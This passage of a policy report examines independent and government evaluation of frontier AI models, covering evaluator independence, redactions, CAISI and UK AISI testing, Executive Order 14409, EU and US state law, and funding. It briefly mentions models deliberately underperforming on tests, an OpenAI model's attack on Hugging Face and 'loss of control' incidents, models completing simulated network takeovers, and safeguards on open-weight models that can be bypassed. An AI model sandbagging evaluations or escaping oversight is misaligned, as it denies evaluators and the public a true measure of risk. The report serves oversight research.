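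Critics also dispute METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others say that METR and Anthropic come from the same AI safety movement. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but companies give it free access to models. Critics who doubt METR's judgement can at least read its past reviews. In May, for example, METR wrote that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

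The condition about different viewpoints applies to whole companies. OpenAI has brought in four organisations, but all of them work on alignment or safeguards. Anthropic's partners cover a wider range of risks, including biology, though only METR can investigate freely.

None of the published terms contain the protection from retaliation requested in the letter. A developer can still retaliate against an unpaid evaluator by withdrawing its access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may help during the six weeks, but OpenAI is not obliged to invite Transluce back after a critical report.

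### The case for redaction

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of how a model could cause harm might help malicious users, and information about training methods or computing power is valuable to rivals. A contract can't undo the disclosure once a rival has learned a secret. Even the evaluators accept redactions on several of these grounds in their letter.

The companies also worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to another developer. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring embedded evaluators from working at another company at the same time. An observer would make candid interviews difficult. Such a ban would shrink an already small pool of specialists, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

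METR instead divides its own staff. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Its team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This is a less burdensome way to protect secrets, but it makes a joint regime harder because the people who know one company's private evidence cannot compare it with another's. Separate teams could still produce comparable results if they filled in the same definition sheet and published their scores.

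The hardest cases are facts that are both commercially valuable and important for judging a risk. A list of permitted redactions cannot settle them, because "intellectual property" can cover almost anything a company knows about its models.

### How to read a redacted finding

Readers should first look for a statement of whether the conclusion depends on the missing evidence. The agreement for METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic allowed METR to include such a statement. An evaluator can also review the redactions. Anthropic gave METR the full text of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the company's argument and the redactions in the public version.

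The company's freedom to choose what to cut also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the passages in a report are unfavourable to the company. If it removes 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the favourable ones, three quarters of the missing passages are unfavourable. If narrow rules lead it to remove 30 per cent of each, only half are, and readers can't infer from a gap whether the missing evidence was favourable. This is the main advantage of fixing the categories of redaction in advance, as Anthropic has done with METR. Apollo's agreement, which rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, has the same aim but is harder to enforce, because an unfavourable passage may also contain a genuine secret.

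Readers cannot always tell that a report has been changed. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising Reuters, reports that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. Their assurance is useful, but tone and emphasis affect how alarmed a reader is, and an evaluator with full editorial control would decide both.

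Transluce is under a larger restriction of this kind. Its agreement bars it from publishing results on internal-only models, so its public report could describe good behaviour in released models while an unreleased one behaved much worse. The Safety and Security Committee would see the complete findings and could act on them, but the public could not check whether it did.

A finding deserves the most trust when the evaluator explains each redaction and says that the public evidence alone supports the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see, readers are relying on the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's independence and past record matter far more.

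### Why access alone is not evidence

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has argued that access alone is not evidence. An evaluator with access to a company's offices and systems still has to choose a question, collect suitable data and show that the data support the answer.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, more documents would not have helped the three outside researchers much without more time to read them. Mother Jones reports that they had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

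Simple statistics show how much evidence a search provides. If an evaluator reads n randomly chosen records and finds no misbehaviour, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about

3 / n

Reading 3,000 records would put the limit at 0.1 per cent, which still allows for 1,000 cases in a million records. If the reviewers notice only half of the real cases, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. The calculation fails if the company picks the records, because it could leave out the worst ones, even by accident. Evaluators should therefore report how many records they searched, who chose them and how often their method detects known examples.

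Time limits matter for the same reason. Transluce's six weeks include the end-of-year holidays, and METR needed 11 weeks for one question at Anthropic. Apollo's six people will have four months, which is more realistic for four claims if they get the right records early enough.

### What OpenAI's pilots leave unmeasured

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. They mainly examine what models tend to do and whether the company would notice, and much less what models can do. Nothing in the published plans would produce a time horizon, a success rate for taking over a network, or a finding on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. All four evaluators could report good results even if a model were extremely capable of cyber attacks.

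OpenAI says it has already arranged external assessments of GPT-5, covering long tasks without human help, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Such tests can continue alongside the pilots, but the outside testers do not automatically get the access that embedded evaluators have.

The pilots could still improve capability measurements. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, its raw reasoning traces may reveal this when the score does not. METR's access to checkpoints from a single training run could also show whether this behaviour increased as the model became more capable. These checks would help readers decide how far to trust a score, but they would not replace the test that produces it.

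Anthropic's arrangements come closer to measuring capabilities, since METR has examined how fast AI is accelerating research there and SecureBio is reviewing the evidence on chemical and biological weapons. But neither company has agreed to let embedded evaluators run the same test at both. In a joint regime, every contract would have to give evaluators the right to run a common test and publish the result. The developers' case for secrecy is weak here, because outsiders could learn little from the score about how a company trained its model. Under Transluce's present terms, however, even that score would stay private if the model were used only inside the company, and that model may be the company's most capable.

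## What governments test by agreement and what the law requires

Although governments can require by law what METR has to negotiate for, the United States and Britain test frontier models under voluntary agreements. The European Union and several US states have passed laws, but these mostly require developers to assess their own models and report the results.

### CAISI's agreements and its reports

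CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other frontier companies. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Private evaluators could not easily match some of these arrangements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and that specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. The number is hard to interpret because NIST does not break it down by company, model or subject,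 and an evaluation may take anything from a few days of automated testing to several weeks of expert work.

CAISI's published reports include three on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber security and software engineering, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the benchmarks used held-out tasks, and CAISI built one of them, PortBench. CAISI also found that the safeguards on another model, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on American models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run it on their own computers can still get around its safeguards.

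These reports also contain some results for American models, which CAISI uses for comparison. The DeepSeek report, for example, has scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But both were already on sale, and the public sees very little of what CAISI finds in unreleased models.

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the halt was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order. Officials also told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally and later published a joint evaluation with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

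The halt had lasting effects. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right.

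Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, has asked the administration to let CAISI publish again where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek warned American companies about security flaws. He also supports a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) and wants it to work with CAISI.

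Some work connected with the centre still reaches the public through a company. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed in partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, with the best scoring about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. A knowledgeable model could therefore score highly, but it would also need to refuse at the right moments to pose a low risk.

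### Britain's 32-step network attack

UK AISI's testing comes closest to a repeated government measurement across developers. It has run models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network.

| Model | Developer | Complete takeovers | 95 per cent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | None | Not calculated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | 11–60 per cent |
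| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2 of 10 | 6–51 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | 31–83 per cent |

The series shows that models from two companies became able to finish the attack within months of each other, but it includes too few attempts to rank the companies. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded eight times in total, a split of six and two or more uneven would occur about 17 per cent of the time. With 40 attempts each, the same success rates of 60 and 20 per cent would be clear evidence of a difference.

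UK AISI's other cyber series, which tracks time horizons, is a better measure of the speed of progress. UK AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the expected growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A government that had planned its testing around the first estimate would have had to change its schedule within three months.

Open-weight models are easier to keep in a recurring series of tests because AISI does not need the developer's permission. AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, its candidates for the strongest open-weight model in cyber security. It used its simulated networks and its short tasks, which have four levels of difficulty.

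For Kimi K3, the British and American institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI reports that the institutes switched off the safeguards of the American models used for comparison, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a network with no defenders. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. A model can therefore complete a long attack on a weak target and still fail at a difficult technical step, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of test in the series.

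UK AISI has less control over its access to the leading American models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In September, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which UK AISI said nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

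In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all. He acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI could later fill a gap in its series if the developer kept the missing checkpoint, but the result would come too late to inform the model's release.

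### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark within 60 days, in consultation with NIST and White House officials. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
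2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still developing qualifies.
4. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Conditions protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
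5. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners that get early access. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days for the government's review. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and 55 per cent in 90, so a 30-day review produces more up-to-date results and delays the developer less. Judging by UK AISI's early plan, 30 days is more than enough for automated tests but may be too short for the most in-depth ones.

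Participation is voluntary only after a model has been designated. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objects that a company cannot opt out of having its model designated by a test it can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the agencies decide whether to tell the developer about an assessment. However, the NSA would normally need the developer's help to run the benchmark on an unreleased model, so Koopman's objection applies most clearly to models already on the market.

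The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary process will miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define the covered category too narrowly or if the review is too short. The order does not specify what resources the agencies will have for the benchmark.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. *Trump Administration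 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

A company that stays out of the framework is still subject to the government's other powers. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June was compulsory, and developers probably consider such powers when they decide whether to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply.

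### One agency sets and applies the standard

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the verdict. No outside expert is in a position to catch an error in the benchmark.

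OpenAI found many faults in SWE-bench Verified after experts had already reviewed it. Researchers could find such faults because they had the tasks and many models' results. In a classified benchmark, there is a realistic risk that a broken task could keep a dangerous model's score just below the threshold for years.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make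 the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

An extra assessor would add time and cost, though the Federation considers both manageable because the centres already hold government contracts. The proposal protects the assessment from developers better than it does from the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell a major customer that its benchmark was faulty. The government could reduce this risk by letting NIST choose the assessors, or by requiring the NSA to answer the assessors' criticisms in writing.

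The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order contains none, so a company refused early access to a powerful defensive tool cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Secrecy keeps tasks out of training data, and tasks based on real attacks could reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers and unpatched flaws. Publishing a very high score for an unreleased model could also help thieves decide which model to steal. But secrecy creates a security risk too, because federal systems full of sensitive model details may attract attackers, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

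These arguments justify hiding the tasks much more than hiding everything else. CAISI published DeepSeek V4's results on PortBench while keeping the test from developers. The NSA could similarly publish a description of the ability its threshold represents, the number of attempts, the safeguard settings and the uncertainty of the results. If even a model's score were too sensitive to publish, cleared assessors could confirm that the test had measured the ability described.

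### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) lists executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia at the meeting. The signatories differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia have announced no such agreement.

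Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor then assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

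The auditor therefore judges whether the controls work, not how capable a model is, so two companies with very different models could both receive good reports. The Accord also has no legal force. It suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", and the Associated Press notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Still, the Accord has had some practical effect, since OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to it.

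The companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards may be the most useful one for a joint regime. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement on how to score a test should be easier to defend than one on how fast to build models. A public body would probably reduce the companies' legal risk further by convening the meetings and publishing the resulting methods.

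The federal government is still preparing a broader policy. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate such models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

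These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office and can proceed in stages:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
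- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

The Commission thus has a power to investigate that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has under its agreements, but Article 92 sets no timetable for repeated tests. The Act also focuses on models on the EU market, so a company may be able to keep a more capable internal model outside its scope.

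The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a recurring measurement. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A company can do without outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

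The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are. It also gives developers less reason to help the field grow, because a failed search is less of a burden than an outside evaluation. The AI Office could keep a list of available evaluators and check it whenever a company reported finding none. It could then use researchers' three levels of access to judge whether evaluators had enough access.

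Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report that explains the risks and why the company considers them acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update it at least every six months. They can skip this routine update if the model and its use have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one.

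A company relying on the first of these exemptions should check what users can now do with the model before deciding that nothing has changed, because people outside the company can learn to get more out of an unchanged model.

Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other means that it meets its duties under the Act.

### What US states require

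California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by stating that none were.

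SB 53 also covers risks from a company's internal use of its models. Developers must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This duty is unusual because public tests miss internal models. However, the law doesn't give the state a right to run the models itself. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

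New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual safety audits from 2028. An auditor can examine records and staff practices that a benchmark does not cover, but can also conclude that a company followed its procedures even if no one has measured what its models can do. A joint regime would benefit if auditors had to check at least one important capability result against the original transcripts.

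Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. The legislature had been considering two bills on the subject since 2025. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify that developers had reduced their models' risks to an acceptable level.

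A register of auditors makes them easier to find and hold responsible, but enrolling does not make them competent. Designated private organisations could develop better tests than the state could write into law, but these organisations may compete by being lenient if developers can choose among them. The state could discourage this by occasionally giving several organisations the same model checkpoint and comparing their results.

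States can also obtain evidence through the courts. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit deals with past events and cannot replace testing, but a court may be able to compel a developer to release records that an embedded evaluator could only request.

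Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes provisions on risk management and independent evaluation. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed that NIST write safety standards and that government and independent experts test models continuously. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that her plan would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

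### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who must take part | What is tested | How often | Who sees the results | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Nobody; five developers have agreed | Capabilities and risks relevant to national security | Before and after releases; no public schedule | Government and the developer; few public reports since June 2026 | No stated penalty |
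| UK AISI agreements | Nobody; major developers have agreed | Capabilities and safeguards | Mostly around releases | The institute and the developer; selected results are public | No penalty; the series has a gap |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, though the NSA can designate a model without consent | Advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government; developers "as appropriate" | No licence is at stake; other federal powers remain |
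| White House Accord | Nobody; six companies have signed | Whether safety controls work | Not stated | Internal team, auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Systemic risks, by the developer and if necessary the Commission | As a continuing duty; no timetable for the Commission's tests | The Commission | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
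| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; signatories commit themselves | Systemic risks, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Before release; updates at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | AI Office; public summaries if needed | The company must show compliance with the Act in another way |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | At each release; every three months or so for internal use | Public summaries; state office for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
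| California auditor laws (2026) | Auditors | The auditors themselves | No schedule for testing models | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Risks covered by the developer's framework | No common schedule of tests | Public framework; incident reports to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers covered by the act | Safety practices, through an audit | Yearly from 2028 | The auditor and the company first | A breach of state law |

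The intervals allow very different amounts of progress. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about 1.6-fold in three months, 2.4-fold in six and 5.9-fold in a year. California's quarterly summaries are frequent enough to follow such growth but contain no common measurement. An annual audit can examine a company's practices, but it would be far too infrequent as the main check on a fast-growing capability.

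None of these arrangements requires two developers to take the same test under the same conditions and publish the results. A joint round could still help a company meet several of its obligations at once. An outside evaluator's result could count towards the Code's requirement for independent testing, and the company could describe it in its California report and give it to its auditor. The evaluator's contract would have to allow these uses, and the company would still need separate arrangements for classified tests.

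The AI Act is the most direct way to turn a voluntary test into a legal duty, because Article 55 already refers to standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. If developers and public bodies agreed on a sound common test, the Commission could ask any company that had not used it to explain why its own method was as good.

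## Who pays

A joint test of several developers' models needs a shared budget. Evaluators publish only scattered cost figures, but these are enough to show which expenses grow with the number of models tested.

### What testing costs

Some tasks require expensive inputs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models can exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. He said his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the team would have to replace any that the software's maker fixed. One developer suggested having its model search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would be cheaper, but each model might then face different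 targets, which would make the results impossible to compare.

Most of the cost of a human baseline is pay for working time. Timing three experts on each of METR's 31 long tasks would cost about $74,000 at an assumed eight hours per attempt and $100 an hour, or more if some tasks took longer. A trial with human participants costs far more. The 22,000 hours of paid participation in the virus-production trial would cost $550,000 at an assumed $25 an hour, excluding staff, materials and the laboratory.

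Computing costs depend on the number of attempts. The specimen definition sheet for the network attack allows four billion tokens for 40 attempts, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens. UK AISI's 71 shorter hacking tasks could add nearly $90,000. In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave the non-profit Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. At these prices, that would be enough to test five models on both the network attack and the shorter tasks.

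Staff are probably the largest cost. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 employees. If the money had to last two years, that would be about $460,000 per person a year, including overheads. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains that METR has to compete with developers on pay because it needs people who might otherwise work for them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that METR could use about $5 million in 2026 for each main area of its work. One of these areas was regular risk assessment across the industry, so $5 million is a rough guide to what a small recurring exercise costs in a year.

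Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. METR's *Updates* report two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure systematically. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that handles unreleased models needs strong security even in a year when it tests only a few.

The yearly cost of a regime can be written as

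C = F + v·n

The average cost of a test is F/n + v, where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of tests (one model in one round counts as one test) and v is the additional cost of each test. F covers most of the cost of building tasks, timing people, keeping a core staff and securing the premises. v covers computing power and the hours that staff spend running a model and reading its transcripts. The average falls as the fixed cost is spread over more models. This is the financial case for a joint regime, since five separate regimes would each have to pay F.

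### Where the money comes from now

Public budgets pay for the government institutes. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The British government started UK AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in 2023. Tax money makes an evaluator independent of developers but not of the government, as the halt to CAISI's publications showed.

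Philanthropy pays for much of non-profits' work. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED, had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR. The money was for Project Canary, which develops tests that all frontier developers can use and evaluates models before release.

METR has grown quickly on donations. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026 it reported that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. That is seven times CAISI's appropriation, although the donors may pay it over several years. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office.

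METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. AVERI accepts such donations. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, says these donors want more accountability in the industry. That may well be true, but many employees also own shares in their employer. Under METR's stricter rule, readers don't have to judge donors' motives.

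Koivula and Tlaie, two researchers on AI policy, call donations unpredictable and too small to support a large field of evaluators. Some organisations also depend heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. METR has difficulty hiring researchers, which money cannot quickly solve.

Developers also let evaluators use their models for free. METR describes the free tokens it receives as significant. At $5 per million tokens, the tokens needed to run the network attack and the 71 hacking tasks once would be worth more than $100,000. The developer can withdraw this free access, so a regime should fix each evaluator's allowance before a round begins and keep it the same whatever the evaluator finds.

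The remaining source of funding is the company being assessed. Anthropic pays for the first phase of Accenture's work, citing the work's importance and urgency, but said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report.

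Other customers might eventually pay. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Brundage expects large businesses that buy AI, and the insurers that cover them, to demand audits. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept testing. But if each developer still hired its own auditor to satisfy the insurer, the auditor would have the same reason to be lenient.

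### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

A field experiment in India tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. The state of Gujarat requires certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports pollution readings to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 of these plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010.

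The researchers left 240 plants under the usual rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit (about $960), enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

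Under the usual rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' longer account for a funder, shows that the false reports clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings under the usual rules fell there, compared with 19 per cent when the engineering colleges measured.

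Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more accurately under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Under the old rules, the market had also pushed fees below the cost of a proper audit. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while properly auditing a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped measurements.

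Gujarat already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors.

In a parallel experiment, inspectors visited some plants 3.1 times a year and others 1.4 times, but preliminary results showed no significant difference in pollution. The researchers think the extra visits had little effect because penalties were still several steps away. This suggests that adding rounds of AI evaluation will achieve little unless somebody has to act on the results.

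### How far the Gujarat result carries over

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as one package, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. They have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped. They also funded the pool with research money, so the trial did not test their recommendation to charge the plants in future.

The setting also differed. Gujarat's law required the audits, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas frontier developers can mostly leave voluntary tests without a penalty. Random assignment was practical in the trial because 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few AI evaluators can test a model for biological risks, and assigning that job at random to a team of network specialists would make the results worse. A regime could choose at random among the evaluators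 qualified for each subject, but some subjects may have only one.

The benefit may also be smaller for non-profit evaluators. The researchers had no data on the large institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants. They suspected that these auditors, mostly non-profits, cared more about their reputation and had less reason to distort results. If so, the trial gives more reason to worry about commercial auditors paid by developers than about METR.

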